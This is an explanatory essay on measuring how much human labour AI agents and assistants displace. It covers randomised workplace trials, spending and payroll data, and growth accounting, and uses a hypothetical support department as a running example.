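The treatment effect is the effect of whatever was randomly assigned, which is usually access to a tool. It doesn't measure how much work the tool replaces. Before the imaginary support department had an agent, its staff closed 40,000 tickets in 16,000 hours, or 2.5 an hour. Suppose a writing assistant raised this by 15%, to about 2.9. The treatment effect would be 15% whether staff closed the same 40,000 tickets in 13,900 hours, which is 13% less work, or closed 46,000 tickets in the same 16,000 hours. In the second case, the assistant would have replaced no human work unless the firm would otherwise have hired people to answer the extra 6,000 tickets.

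*The Last Human Gate* (2026), a paper on automating governance reviews, uses a stricter test for substitution. The AI must do tasks that people used to do, and the same output at the same quality must take less human labour. Few trials measure tasks, labour, output and quality together.

### Designing a trial

The firm first has to choose what to randomise.

| Chance decides which … get AI | Main advantage | Main weakness |
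|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Compares the same person with and without AI | People can hold back tasks they want to do with AI |
| People | Simple to run | Colleagues affect each other's work |
| Teams | Includes effects on colleagues | There are few teams, so the result is imprecise |
| Customers | Includes changes in what customers ask for | The same staff may serve both groups |

The loss of precision with teams can be large, because people in one team have the same manager and the same kind of work. A standard formula gives the number of independently assigned people who would provide as much information:

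effective number = number of people ÷ (1 + (team size − 1) × correlation within teams)

With 100 people in ten teams of ten and a correlation of 0.1, the effective number is 100 ÷ 1.9, or about 53.

A firm that plans to give everyone the AI can stagger the rollout and use the workers still waiting as the comparison group. This works only if the rollout dates are unrelated to how people perform. If the best workers get the tool first, their skill will look like an effect of the tool in a simple comparison. *Engaging Customers with AI in Online Chats* (Zhang and Narayandas, 2026) tested for this problem by checking whether workers' characteristics before the rollout predicted how early they got access. The study covered 138 customer service workers and more than 250,000 conversations over a year, according to Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Fast-Talking AI Chat Agent*.

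The firm must also choose what the comparison group goes without. If its members can still use ChatGPT, the trial measures the effect of adding one more tool, not the effect of AI as a whole. The two groups should differ only in their access to AI. In *When AI Decides*, Fang, Yuan and Zhang randomised nearly a million customers of an online shopping platform. One group received AI-generated offers to keep the goods and take a partial refund, while the other had to return the goods for a full refund. The platform can use the result to decide whether to adopt the new system, but the result combines the effect of the AI with the effect of a more convenient refund policy. To find out how much work the AI replaces, the platform would need a third group in which people rather than the AI decide on the same partial refunds.

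Speed and output are easy to record, but measuring displaced hours requires tracking all the time people spend working and the quality of the work. The trial also has to last long enough for people to learn the tool and for customers to adjust.

### Trials that give workers a tool

In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) followed 5,172 customer support workers as their firm introduced an AI assistant in stages. Workers with access resolved 15% more issues an hour on average. Less experienced and less skilled workers improved in both speed and quality, while the most experienced and skilled became slightly faster but did slightly worse work. The hours saved therefore depend on who works in a department, and a firm with mostly veteran staff should expect a smaller gain than 15%.

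Workers who have access to an AI assistant also don't always use it. In another trial of an assistant for customer service workers, at the Chinese company Alibaba, the lowest-rated fifth of workers followed 39% of its suggestions and the highest-rated fifth followed only 18%, according to *Generative AI in Action* (2026).

The distinction between access and use also explains why a single trial can produce several headline numbers. Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues (2025), in *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI*, studied 7,137 workers at 66 large firms. Half of them, chosen at random, got Microsoft's Copilot assistant in their email, documents and meetings for six months. Frontier's *The Future of Work in the AI Era* (2026) gives the result as about two fewer hours of email a week for active users. In the May 2025 version of the paper, workers given access spent 1.3 fewer hours on email,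 whether or not they used the assistant, and those who used it in more than half of the weeks spent 3.6 fewer. The two figures are related:

effect on regular users = effect of access ÷ increase in the share of regular users

They imply that access raised the share of regular users by about 36 percentage points (1.3 ÷ 3.6). The formula attributes the entire saving to these additional regular users, so 3.6 hours is too high if occasional users also saved time. A firm deciding whether to buy licences for everyone should use the 1.3-hour figure.

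Neither figure measures displaced hours, because the time saved on email stayed in the working week. The workers had longer stretches without email, but they spent about as much time in meetings as before and did not write significantly more documents. Dillon and colleagues detected no shift of tasks or responsibilities. Workers with the assistant answered as many email conversations as their colleagues, according to the companion paper, *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025). Although meeting time did not change on average, it fell significantly in some firms and rose significantly in about as many others.

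An experiment at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble came closer to measuring substitution because it varied the number of people as well as whether they had AI. Frontier reports that individuals with AI matched the performance of two-person teams without it on product innovation challenges. If both took equally long, one person with AI used half the human hours. This does not show that the company could halve its innovation staff, because the result applies only to the challenges tested and AI's effect depends heavily on the task. In another experiment that Frontier describes, which involved 758 consultants, those using AI completed tasks that suited it 25% faster but were 19% less likely to solve a task that researchers had chosen to be beyond its ability.

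### Trials in which AI takes the worker's place

In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) tested replacing people with AI in one whole stage of hiring, the interview. They worked with PSG Global Solutions, a recruitment company that fills customer service jobs in the Philippines. Between March and June 2025, the experiment randomly assigned 67,056 eligible applications to one of three groups. An AI voice agent interviewed the first group, a human recruiter interviewed the second, and applicants in the third could choose between the two. The AI followed the same interview guide as the recruiters, and in every group a recruiter reviewed the interview and a standardised test before deciding whether to offer a job.

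| | AI interviewer | Human interviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | 40,103 | 13,557 |
| Received an offer | 9.73% | 8.70% |
| Median time from interview to decision (people hired by remote interview) | 6.7 days | 2.6 days |

Applicants in the AI group were 12% more likely to get an offer, 18% more likely to start the job and 17% more likely to stay at least a month. These averages cover everyone assigned to the AI, including the 5% who refused to talk to it and the 7% whose call had technical problems. In the 2026 version of the paper, Jabarian and Henkel also report no decline in the productivity of the people hired. Only 15% of the recruiters surveyed had predicted a higher offer rate. When applicants could choose, 78% chose the AI.

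This is strong evidence that AI can conduct these interviews, but it doesn't show how many hours of recruiters' work the AI replaced. Suppose an interview takes a recruiter 15 minutes, so that 1,000 AI interviews save 250 hours of interviewing. Someone still has to review each interview, and a recruiter who didn't conduct it may need longer to judge it. If each review takes five extra minutes, the net saving is 167 hours, and if it takes fifteen, there is none. The longer wait for a decision suggests that reviewing became the bottleneck, but the wait was measured in elapsed days, so it could reflect a queue as easily as slower work.

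Jabarian and Henkel's cost estimates also leave out the review. With low wages and low AI prices, they estimate that an interview costs $2.48 with a person and $1.30 with the AI. At a saving of $1.18 per interview, the AI pays off a $10,000 setup cost after 8,475 interviews. But if reviewing an AI interview costs $1.18 more than reviewing a person's, the AI never pays off.

Counting only interviews could also understate the effect. If applicants are 18% more likely to start the job, a firm that needs a fixed number of new employees can interview about 15% fewer applicants (1 − 1 ÷ 1.18). *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of research on AI in recruitment, warns that the trial covered only one provider, one labour market and one kind of job. PSG seems to have found the method useful, since Jabarian told Chicago Booth Review (*Are AI Interviews Better?*) that the company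 now uses randomised trials to deploy its own AI.

*Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026), by Lauren Xiaoyuan Lu and her co-authors, describes a trial of an agent that dealt directly with customers on Alibaba's shopping site Taobao. In August 2024, the company randomly gave the agent to about half of 647 customer service workers for 17 days. Software decided which chats the agent could try. If a worker had the agent, these chats went to it, and the worker watched and could take over.

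The agent finished 35% of its chats without a person taking over. But only 5.8% of all chats were eligible, so an agent deployed to every worker would finish about 2% of all chats by itself (0.35 × 0.058), which is closer to what the firm would notice.

Those chats were about 48% shorter than similar chats that people handled. The paper reports 64.6%, but that figure is a difference between logarithms, before conversion to a percentage change. After the same conversion, chats that a person took over for technical reasons lasted 21% longer than similar human chats, and those taken over because the customer had become frustrated lasted 50% longer. The researchers matched each chat to a human chat on twelve characteristics, but which chats needed a person was not random, and the agent probably finished the ones that would have been simple anyway. The fully randomised comparison covers all eligible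 chats, which became about 15% shorter.

Shorter chats do not necessarily mean less human work. Workers handled about three chats at once. The average chat lasted 462 seconds, and the worker was active in it for 248 of them. If a worker watches the agent closely, a chat can take half as long and still need as much attention. Lu and her co-authors had data on active time but used chat duration as their main measure of speed. To estimate displaced hours, they would need to compare active time per worker, including time spent watching the agent, for the same number of chats.

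Customers' ratings of eligible chats also fell, by 0.41 points on a five-point scale. The share of customers who came back with the same problem within a week rose significantly when the researchers averaged the data by hour, but did not change significantly when they averaged it by day. Returning customers create more work, so this uncertainty affects the estimates of both work replaced and quality.

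In *Collaborating with AI Agents* (2025), Ju and Aral recruited 2,234 people online and randomly assigned them to work with either another person or an AI agent. The teams made 11,024 advertisements for a think tank's annual report. The agent could write and edit text, choose images and send messages, but could not submit the finished ads.

People with an AI partner each produced 50% more ads than people paired with another person, according to the October 2026 version of the paper. One person and an agent therefore made about three-quarters as many ads as two people (1.5 ÷ 2). To get the same number of ads, a firm would need a third fewer people (1 − 1 ÷ 1.5), assuming everyone worked equally long. Some of the advantage may come from avoiding the effort of working with another person, since human pairs sent a larger share of social and emotional messages. The trial had no group of people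 working alone, so it can't separate the agent's contribution from that saved effort.

More ads aren't always more useful work either. The ads from human–AI teams had better text, worse images and less variety. Ju and Aral ran ads from both kinds of team on the social network X, where the ads got about five million views and performed similarly overall. A think tank with one report to promote may have no use for the extra ads.

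### When people refuse to work without AI

Trials need people who will work without AI, and they are becoming hard to find. METR's first trial with software developers, in early 2025, did not have this problem. Fortune reported that it enlisted 16 experienced developers, who listed tasks from their own open-source projects. METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task. The developers expected AI to cut the time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had saved 20%, but tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%.

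The slowdown finding is out of date, since it describes the tools of early 2025. The gap between felt and measured speed matters more for other studies, because many surveys rely on people's own estimates of their speed.

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported in February that tasks took 18% less time with AI for the ten developers who had also been in the first trial (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less for the 47 new ones (from 15% less to 9% more). Neither result rules out a slowdown. METR considers the data unreliable and thinks the true speedup is probably larger.

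The main reason is selection. More developers than before declined to take part because they did not want to do half of their work without AI. METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made this worse. Among those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One developer avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

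Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take four hours by hand. AI halves the time for five of them and makes no difference to the others, so it saves 25% overall. If she leaves three of the five that AI speeds up out of the trial, the trial covers seven tasks, and AI appears to save only 14%.

Other problems arose after the tasks were randomly assigned. Some developers were less likely to finish a task if they had to do it without AI, and one finished none of the tasks assigned without it. Developers who ran several agents at once had trouble reporting how long a task took, because they worked on other things while the agents ran. The Next Web's *Developers won't work without AI anymore* reports that METR published a survey in May instead of repeating the experiment, so it again relied on developers' own estimates.

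METR is considering several remedies. Shorter and better-paid trials might persuade more people to take part. Giving everyone the same tasks would stop developers from choosing which to submit, but the tasks would be less like their normal work. Randomising developers instead of tasks would also stop this, but even more developers might refuse to take part if they could be assigned to work without AI for the whole trial. A firm can avoid much of the problem in work such as customer support, where requests come from outside and software assigns them, because staff can't hold back a ticket they haven't seen.

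### Effects on colleagues

Even with random assignment, one person's AI can affect colleagues' results, as may have happened among Anthropic's engineers. Suppose half of the support department gets a writing assistant and everyone answers tickets from the same queue. Each person with the assistant closes ten more tickets a week, but no more tickets come in, so each of the others closes ten fewer. The difference between the groups is 20 tickets per person a week, even though the department closes no more than before.

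The firm could avoid this by giving each group its own queue, or by randomising whole departments. It could also give the assistant to a quarter of the staff in some departments and three-quarters in others. If staff without the assistant close fewer tickets in departments where more of their colleagues have it, the firm can estimate how much work moved to those colleagues.

The AI can also change how the same person does other work. On Taobao, workers with the agent finished their remaining chats 1.8% faster and got slightly better ratings for them, perhaps because they switched between chats less often. These chats outnumbered those eligible for the agent by sixteen to one. If both kinds last equally long on average, the remaining chats account for more than half of the total time saved, and a study of only the agent's chats would have missed that saving.

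In the Copilot trial, workers typically had only one close coworker with the assistant. That kept the comparison fairly clean but made the trial a poor test of what happens when a whole team has AI. A team might stop writing minutes, or drop a meeting, only once everyone can get a summary.

### Why headcount changes after the trial

Most trials end before a firm would change its staffing. The Taobao trial lasted 17 days and the Copilot trial six months. Harvard Business School researchers registered a trial of AI agents at a large enterprise, *Experimental Evidence of Agentic AI at Work*, with planned dates of 17 to 27 February 2026. Firms usually set hiring budgets for a year, and few would dismiss people because of an experiment that might fail.

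Even a firm that wants fewer staff may wait for people to leave. If AI makes ten of 100 jobs unnecessary and 12% of staff resign each year, the firm can get down to 90 people in about ten months without dismissing anyone. Jabarian and Henkel cite estimates of up to 60% annual turnover in US call centres, and at that rate the same reduction would take two months.

A trial that randomises individuals cannot show a change in headcount, however long it lasts, because headcount is measured per department. To measure that change, the firm would have to randomise departments and let each hire according to its own needs. Few firms have enough similar departments for a precise result, so hours are a better outcome to measure in most trials.

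Longer trials have their own drawback, because AI changes quickly. The Taobao paper appeared in May 2026, 21 months after the trial, and firms can now buy far more capable agents. If a provider updates its model during a trial, the result is an average over two products. The firm should keep the same version throughout or, if it can't, record which version handled each task and analyse each version's results separately.

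### A trial for the support department

The support department could measure displaced hours by routing tickets at random. *Boundaries of Generative AI Capabilities in Multi-tasking Environments*, an experiment listed in the AEA RCT Registry, uses a similar method. Students play customers and talk to human or AI agents in random order, without knowing which. The experiment keeps the number of agents fixed at three people and one AI, which makes their performance easier to compare but prevents AI from reducing the number of people.

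The department should assign customers instead of single tickets, and keep each customer in the same group for the whole trial. Suppose it has 20,000 customers and assigns half to each group. The agent can answer easy tickets from the first group, while people answer everything from the second. With the figures used for the department so far, a month would look like this:

| | Agent group | Human-only group |
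|---|---|---|
| Customers | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Easy tickets | 19,000 (people close 4,000) | 11,000 |
| Hard tickets | 11,000 | 11,000 |
| Hours answering | 800 + 6,600 = 7,400 | 2,200 + 6,600 = 8,800 |
| Hours checking | 600 | 0 |
| All human hours | 8,000 | 8,800 |

The agent displaces 800 hours a month in its group, or 9%. For all 20,000 customers, that would be 1,600 hours a month. Previously, the department could get this figure only by assuming what would have happened without the agent.

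Assigning single tickets instead of customers would give an estimate three times too high. At a saving of 9.6 minutes per ticket after checking, the agent's 30,000 tickets would come to 4,800 hours, but this counts 16,000 tickets that customers send only because replies are quick. Assigning customers makes it possible to detect these extra tickets, because customers in the human-only group never get quick replies and so send fewer tickets.

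The department has to count all the time people spend in both groups: answering, checking, taking over from the agent and dealing with customers who come back. It should also count the time people outside the department spend maintaining the agent. If that takes 200 hours a month, the total saving falls from 1,600 hours to 1,400 (8%). Software can log most of this time by ticket, as Taobao's system did.

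Both groups must follow the same staffing rule, such as having just enough people to answer customers within four hours, even if they end up with different numbers of staff. Under that rule, the human-only group would need 55 people and the agent group 50. If the department instead assigned 50 people to each, both groups would work 8,000 hours and the agent would appear to replace no work, while customers in the human-only group waited longer and longer. The trial therefore requires the firm to pay for five people it might not otherwise have hired. Each group also needs its own queue, because in a shared queue the agent would shorten the wait for everyone. The firm can rotate staff between the groups at random each week so that neither has the better workers.

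The precision of the result depends on the number of customers. The human-only group uses an average of 52.8 minutes of staff time per customer, and the agent group uses 48. If this time varies between customers with a standard deviation of 80 minutes, the 95% confidence interval for the 4.8-minute difference is about 2.6 to 7.0 minutes, so the agent displaced between 5% and 13% of the hours. With only 1,000 customers in each group, the interval would include zero.

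After the trial, the department could keep a small, randomly chosen group of customers served only by people, so that it has a current comparison each time it changes the agent. If the group were 5% of customers, or 1,000 customers, one month of data would give too imprecise an estimate, but the department could combine several months in which it used the same version of the agent. It would also need to choose a new random group from time to time, because customers who always wait for a person may eventually leave.

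## Working from spending, payroll and output accounts

Few firms will run a trial for every agent they buy, and outside researchers can rarely run one. But nearly every firm records what it pays its suppliers, whom it employs and what it sells, and most did so long before they had AI agents. Researchers can use these records to compare thousands of firms over several years. But accounts record money and people rather than tasks, so researchers have to infer from a change in spending or staffing that AI took over some work.

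### From freelancers to AI subscriptions

Stevens (2026), in *Payrolls to Prompts*, looked for signs that AI was replacing freelancers in the card payments and bills that Ramp handles for other firms. Freelance work is a good place to look because firms buy it by the task and can stop at any time. Stevens selected firms that paid online freelance marketplaces, such as Upwork and Fiverr, in each of the first two quarters of 2022, before ChatGPT came out. Between the end of 2021 and the third quarter of 2025, the marketplaces' share of spending fell from 0.66% to 0.14%, while OpenAI and Anthropic's share rose from zero to 2.85%.

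These totals don't show whether the firms that cut back on freelancers were the ones that bought AI. Stevens therefore compared firms by how much they had relied on freelancers in the second quarter of 2022, using the kind of two-way fixed effects model that Wilmers and colleagues used for Anthropic's engineers:

share of spending = firm effect + quarter effect + effect of earlier reliance on freelancers in that quarter + everything else

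sᵢₜ = αᵢ + γₜ + δₜEᵢ + εᵢₜ

Here s is the share of firm i's spending in quarter t that goes to freelancers or to AI, and α and γ are the firm and quarter effects. E is the firm's earlier reliance on freelancers, and δ measures how much more the share changed in firms that relied on them heavily. Stevens estimated the model once for freelancers and once for AI, then divided the AI δ by the freelance δ to get the AI spending that accompanies each dollar of lost freelance work.

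By the third quarter of 2025, the heaviest users' freelance share had fallen 15 percentage points more than the lightest users' share, and the heaviest users' AI share had risen 0.8 points more. Stevens's main finding is that the heaviest users replaced $1 of freelance work with $0.03 of AI, which he describes as a "20 to 25x" cost saving.

The figures are not quite consistent. Dividing 0.8 by 15 gives about $0.05, or a 19-fold saving, while $0.03 would mean a 33-fold saving. The $0.03 comes from a simulation that resamples the data, so it needn't equal the simple ratio, but the stated saving matches neither result. The next group of firms spent $0.30 on AI for each dollar of lost freelance work, only about a threefold saving. Stevens thinks the true figure is probably between those of the two groups, which leaves a tenfold range from $0.03 to $0.30.

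Part of the fall in freelance spending could come from the way Stevens chose the firms. All of them were paying freelancers in early 2022, so the data include firms that later stopped but none that started later. Suppose that each year a quarter of the firms using freelancers stop and the same number of other firms start. The total stays constant, but after three years 42% of the original firms (0.75³) would still be paying freelancers. In Stevens's data, fewer than half still were. Ordinary turnover would also produce the largest falls among the heaviest users, because when a firm that spends 80% of its money on freelancers stops, its share falls by 80 points, compared with 5 points for a firm that spends 5%.

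Measuring spending in shares rather than dollars can make this turnover look like substitution. Suppose a firm spends $100,000 a quarter, including $50,000 on freelancers and $2,000 on AI. If it drops the freelancers because a project has ended, their share falls from 50% to zero, and AI's share rises from 2% to 4% because total spending has halved. The ratio of AI's gain to the freelancers' loss is 0.04, as if AI had replaced the freelancers at one twenty-fifth of the cost, although the firm bought no more AI.

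The $0.03 also leaves out much of the AI that these firms bought. The quarter effect removes the rise in AI spending that all firms share, so δ measures only the additional rise among heavy users of freelancers. If the lightest users' AI share rose by 2 points, the heaviest users' rose by 2.8, and each dollar of lost freelance work came with $0.19 of AI spending (2.8 ÷ 15) rather than $0.05.

Stevens acknowledges that the heaviest users' freelance share was significantly higher at the end of 2021 than in early 2022, so it may have been falling before ChatGPT. He points out that the later fall was much larger and lasted. He left out Google, Meta and Microsoft because he couldn't reliably identify payments for their AI products, and the data don't show what firms spend on running models themselves.

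The payments also exclude staff time. If an employee spends three hours using a $20 subscription to write something that a freelancer charged $400 for, the firm's payments fall by $380. But the firm has also used $120 of the employee's time, at $40 an hour.

Even a reliable ratio for freelancers wouldn't apply to employees, because a firm can simply stop buying logos from a freelancer, but an employee who used to draw them has other tasks too. AI's share of spending rose by 2.85 percentage points while the share spent on freelance work fell by 0.52, so most of the AI spending must have gone to something other than replacing these freelancers.

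### What a cost share measures

It is tempting to treat AI's share of a firm's costs as its share of the work. In the imaginary support department, the agent accounts for 3% of the cost but 29% of the output in human-equivalent hours. To get from one to the other, a researcher needs to know how much AI costs compared with the people it replaces:

value of human work replaced = AI spending ÷ AI spending per dollar of human work replaced

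The department pays $15,000 a month for its agent. At Stevens's figure of $0.03 of agent spending per dollar of human work replaced, the agent would be replacing $500,000 of work a month, more than the department's whole wage bill of $480,000. At $0.30 per dollar, it would be replacing $50,000.

The department's ratio of agent costs to wages saved depends on which costs and tickets the calculation includes. The agent costs $0.50 per ticket and a person costs $6, a ratio of 0.08. Adding $1.20 per ticket for checking raises the ratio to 0.28. Across the whole department, the agent displaces 1,600 hours of work worth $48,000, and the ratio of its bill to those wages is 0.31. A researcher with only invoices and price lists would calculate 0.08 and overstate the wages saved almost fourfold.

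Stevens's 2.85% is AI's share of card payments and bills, which normally exclude wages. If a firm's wage bill is as large as its other spending, AI makes up only about 1.4% of its total costs.

A cost share gives a rough lower bound on what AI is worth to a firm, because a firm that keeps paying $15,000 a month presumably expects at least that much benefit. But the benefit could be faster replies or more sales, so the bill isn't a lower bound on the work replaced.

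### Hiring at firms that buy AI

The finding that firms investing heavily in AI grew their headcount by about 10% also comes from Ramp's data. In *A New Look at AI’s Impact on Jobs*, Kharazian, Simon and Stevens (2026) matched the data with online professional profiles to estimate headcount at 21,559 US firms. They counted a firm as an adopter once it had spent at least $100 on AI in each of three consecutive months, then grouped adopters by their AI spending per employee in those months.

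| | Light spenders | Heavy spenders |
|---|---|---|
| Firms | 3,969 | 1,664 |
| Average headcount before adoption | 193 | 27 |
| AI spending per employee per month | $2.78 | $33.67 |
| Change in headcount over the next two years (average) | −0.6% (not significant) | +10.2% |
| Change in entry-level headcount | −1.7% (not significant) | +12.0% |

Firms that never adopted AI were already growing more slowly, so Kharazian and colleagues compared adopters with firms that would adopt later but hadn't yet. This comparison doesn't remove the effect of whatever led a firm to adopt when it did. A start-up that has just raised money may buy AI tools and hire staff in the same month. A third of adopters had venture capital, compared with a tenth of firms that never adopted. Among the heavy spenders, headcount also differed significantly from the comparison group's in three of the eleven months tested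 before adoption, while chance alone would produce a significant difference in about one month in twenty.

An effect this large is hard to attribute to AI alone. By the eighteenth month, heavy spenders' headcount was about 32% higher than if they had grown like the comparison firms, but their initial AI spending was only about 0.3% of the average salary of $125,683. New funding or a successful product is a simpler explanation for that much hiring, although AI could be worth far more than it costs.

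For light spenders, who make up 70% of adopters, the confidence interval runs from about 4% fewer staff to about 3% more, so the result doesn't rule out an effect of AI on their headcount. Even where headcount grew, the study can't show how many people the firms would have hired if their AI tools had done less of the work.

### Young workers on the payroll

Payroll records are more complete than professional profiles and show each worker's age. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from ADP, which runs payrolls for many US firms. The August 2026 version follows a fixed set of firms, with 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees in total, from January 2021 to June 2026. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen sorted occupations into five groups by the 2023 beta scores and compared employment across the groups for workers of different ages.

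Overall employment in the sample rose by about 6% after November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and by about 4% in the most exposed group. Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, it fell by 11% in the two most exposed groups and rose by 10% in the other three:

shortfall = 1 − (0.89 ÷ 1.10) = 19%

Experienced workers show no comparable gap. On the same measure, the gap for young workers was 15% in July 2025, so it has kept widening. It comes from firms hiring fewer young people into exposed occupations rather than dismissing more of them, which fits Anthropic's interviews. Young workers in those occupations left their jobs no more often than others did.

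A gap like this could also arise because young people in exposed occupations tend to work for firms that are doing badly. To test for this, Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared exposure groups within the same firm, separately for each age group:

log of expected employment = firm-and-group effect + firm-and-month effect + gap between exposure groups in that month

Suppose a firm employs 20 young people in the least exposed occupations and 20 in the most exposed, and later employs 24 in the least exposed and 18 in the most exposed. The gap is 25% (1 − 0.9 ÷ 1.2). If a recession then halves both numbers, to 12 and 9, the gap stays at 25% because the firm-and-month effect absorbs anything that changes both groups in the same proportion.

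| Workers aged 22–25, compared with the least exposed group | Most exposed group | Next most exposed group |
|---|---|---|
| All firms together | −19 points | −16 points |
| Within firms | −6.8 log points (about −7%) | −11.3 log points (about −11%) |
| Within firms, with the August 2025 version's stricter rules for including firms | −5.3 log points (not significant) | −12.8 log points (about −12%) |

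The within-firm estimates are smaller, so differences between firms may explain much of the gap, particularly for the most exposed group. That group's estimate is also unstable. Under the same strict rules, it was −11.7 log points in August 2025, before the researchers improved how they match and fill in occupation codes. The estimate for the next group has been more stable. If AI alone caused the decline, we might expect the most exposed occupations to lose the most, though exposure isn't the same as use.

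The within-firm method could detect hires the support department didn't make, even though its headcount never fell. If the firm's other departments grew by 10% along with the business while support stayed at 100 people, support would be 9% smaller than if it had kept pace (1 − 1 ÷ 1.1), which matches the share of hours the agent displaced. This works only if support would otherwise have grown as fast as the other departments.

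### Explanations other than AI

Education is the most serious rival explanation for the gap in young workers' employment. Exposed occupations employ many more graduates, and the pandemic may have left recent graduates less well prepared. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues allow for the share of graduates in each occupation, the gap between the most and least exposed groups falls from 18 points to 9 in the firms they can follow from 2018. In the larger set they can follow from 2021, it falls from 19 points to 6 and is no longer statistically significant.

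The adjustment may also remove some of AI's real effect. If language models are best at knowledge learned from textbooks, AI should reduce hiring most in graduates' occupations. The researchers therefore treat the estimates with and without the adjustment as a range.

Exposed occupations gained about 13 points on the least exposed during the pandemic and have since lost about 30, which leaves them about 17 points below their relative position in 2018–2019. They were back at that position by late 2022, so a simple return to normal should have stopped by then. The decline continued for more than three years afterward, which makes a lasting cause more likely but doesn't identify AI as the cause.

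ADP's data aren't enough to settle this, because the firms are anonymous and researchers can't check which of them use AI. Other researchers have compared employment with AI adoption at firms, and their results conflict. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026), Humlum and Vestergaard found the same age pattern in Denmark but no relationship with whether a firm encouraged staff to use AI. Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger found that junior employment fell sharply at firms that adopted AI compared with those that didn't. The Danish result is a reason not to count every missing junior hire in an exposed occupation as work that AI replaced.

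### Why Yale finds no detectable change

The Budget Lab at Yale, a policy research centre, has repeatedly found no clear effect of AI on overall US employment. Fortune (2026) reported in February that the lab tracks the mix of occupations and how long people from occupations highly exposed to AI stay unemployed, and that neither showed signs of major disruption. A follow-up by Gimbel, Kendall and Nunn allowed for other differences between exposed and unexposed occupations and found no relationship between exposure and aggregate employment. An analysis dated 14 October still found no clear link between AI use and employment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

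Both sets of results can be right, because the Stanford gap concerns a small part of the workforce. Workers aged 22 to 25 held 7.4% of the jobs in the lab's payroll sample when ChatGPT came out, and about 57% of workers that age in the *Canaries* data were in the two most exposed groups. If AI caused the entire gap, it reduced employment by about 0.9% of all jobs:

0.074 × 0.57 × (1.10 − 0.89) ≈ 0.009

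A change of that size, spread over three and a half years, is hard to distinguish from ordinary movements in national employment. Some changes would also not show up in Yale's measures. For example, if a firm hires an experienced programmer instead of a junior one, the mix of occupations stays the same.

The data differ as well. Yale uses the Current Population Survey, a monthly household survey that covers the whole country but includes few people of any one age in any one occupation. Brynjolfsson and colleagues got very noisy results when they tried to reproduce their analysis with it. ADP's records contain far more workers, but the sample leans towards larger firms and exposed occupations. It also follows only firms that survive, which favours those that do well. Employment in the sample grew by 6.3%, twice the national rate.

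The Census Bureau's larger annual survey allows a more direct check, but only up to 2024. Young workers' employment in that survey has grown 2 percentage points less in the most exposed occupations than in the least exposed since 2022, a difference too small to be significant. The difference in ADP's data over the same period was 13 points.

| Gap between most and least exposed occupations, ages 22–25, 2022 to 2024 | Census survey | ADP |
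|---|---|---|
| Professional services, information and finance | −21 points | −23 points |
| Education, health and public administration | +25 points | −7 points |
| All sectors | −2 points | −13 points |

The two sources agree closely on white-collar industries but disagree on schools, hospitals and government. ADP's sample has too many young workers from white-collar industries (34%, against 22% nationally) and too few from schools, hospitals and government (16%, against 24%). A change in how the Census Bureau weights its survey may also explain part of the difference. The 19% shortfall is therefore better evidence about firms like ADP's clients than about the whole economy.

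Studies of unemployment can also miss a change in employment within an occupation, because a graduate who fails to find work as an analyst and becomes a shop assistant isn't unemployed. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no significant rise in recent graduates' unemployment in the summer of 2026 relative to older graduates or to young people without degrees, even when they included people who had stopped looking but still wanted a job. But some graduates may have moved into less exposed occupations. In the ADP data, young people's employment grew in those occupations, though not by enough to offset the losses elsewhere.

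Studies also disagree because they measure exposure differently, as Brookings notes in its review of this research. The choice of measure seems to matter less here than the choice of data, since Brynjolfsson and colleagues found similar patterns with five alternative measures.

### Where an agent appears in output accounts

Payrolls show who works at a firm but not how much it produces. Economists use growth accounting to divide a rise in output between additional inputs and everything else:

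growth in output = (labour's cost share × growth in labour) + (capital's cost share × growth in capital) + (purchases' cost share × growth in purchases) + growth in total factor productivity

Total factor productivity is the part of the growth that a rise in measured inputs doesn't explain. It includes better technology and management, but also errors in measuring the other terms.

Where an agent appears in a firm's accounts depends on who runs it. If the firm rents the agent, the bill counts as a purchased service. If the firm runs a model on its own machines, the servers and any software it develops count as capital, the engineers' time as labour and the electricity as a purchase. None of these categories is specific to AI, so the published accounts of a firm with agents may show only that it spends more on software or equipment.

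Whether a firm rents its agent or runs it on its own servers can also make identical work look more or less productive. Suppose two support contractors each have 100 staff and monthly revenue of $600,000. One rents its agent for $15,000 a month, and the other runs the same agent on its own servers, which cost it $15,000 a month. Economists often measure output as value added, which is revenue minus purchases. The rent counts as a purchase, but the cost of owned servers does not. If neither firm buys anything else, monthly value added per worker is $5,850 at the firm that rents and $6,000 at the firm that owns its servers. The second firm looks more productive, although its agent and staff do the same work.

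In the imaginary support department, staff hours stayed at 16,000 while the work done, weighted by the time people would need, rose by 30%, from 16,000 to 20,800 human-equivalent hours. The agent is a new purchase, so its growth rate from zero is undefined. At constant prices, its contribution is its cost as a share of the original costs, $15,000 ÷ $480,000, or about 3%. Growth accounting therefore attributes 3 of the 30 points to the agent and leaves the other 27 as unexplained productivity. (Dividing 1.30 by 1.03, the more exact method for changes this large, gives 26%.)

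The method attributes so little to the agent because it values each input at what it costs. That is reasonable if firms buy more of an input until the last dollar spent on it brings in about a dollar. It works badly for an agent that answers a $6 ticket for $0.50. The method counts almost all of the difference as productivity, without attributing it to AI.

How much productivity appears to rise also depends on what counts as output.

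| Output of the support department | Growth in output | Growth in inputs | Unexplained productivity growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tickets closed | 50% | 3% | 45% |
| Work weighted by time | 30% | 3% | 26% |
| Revenue, if clients pay a fixed fee per customer | 10% | 3% | 7% |

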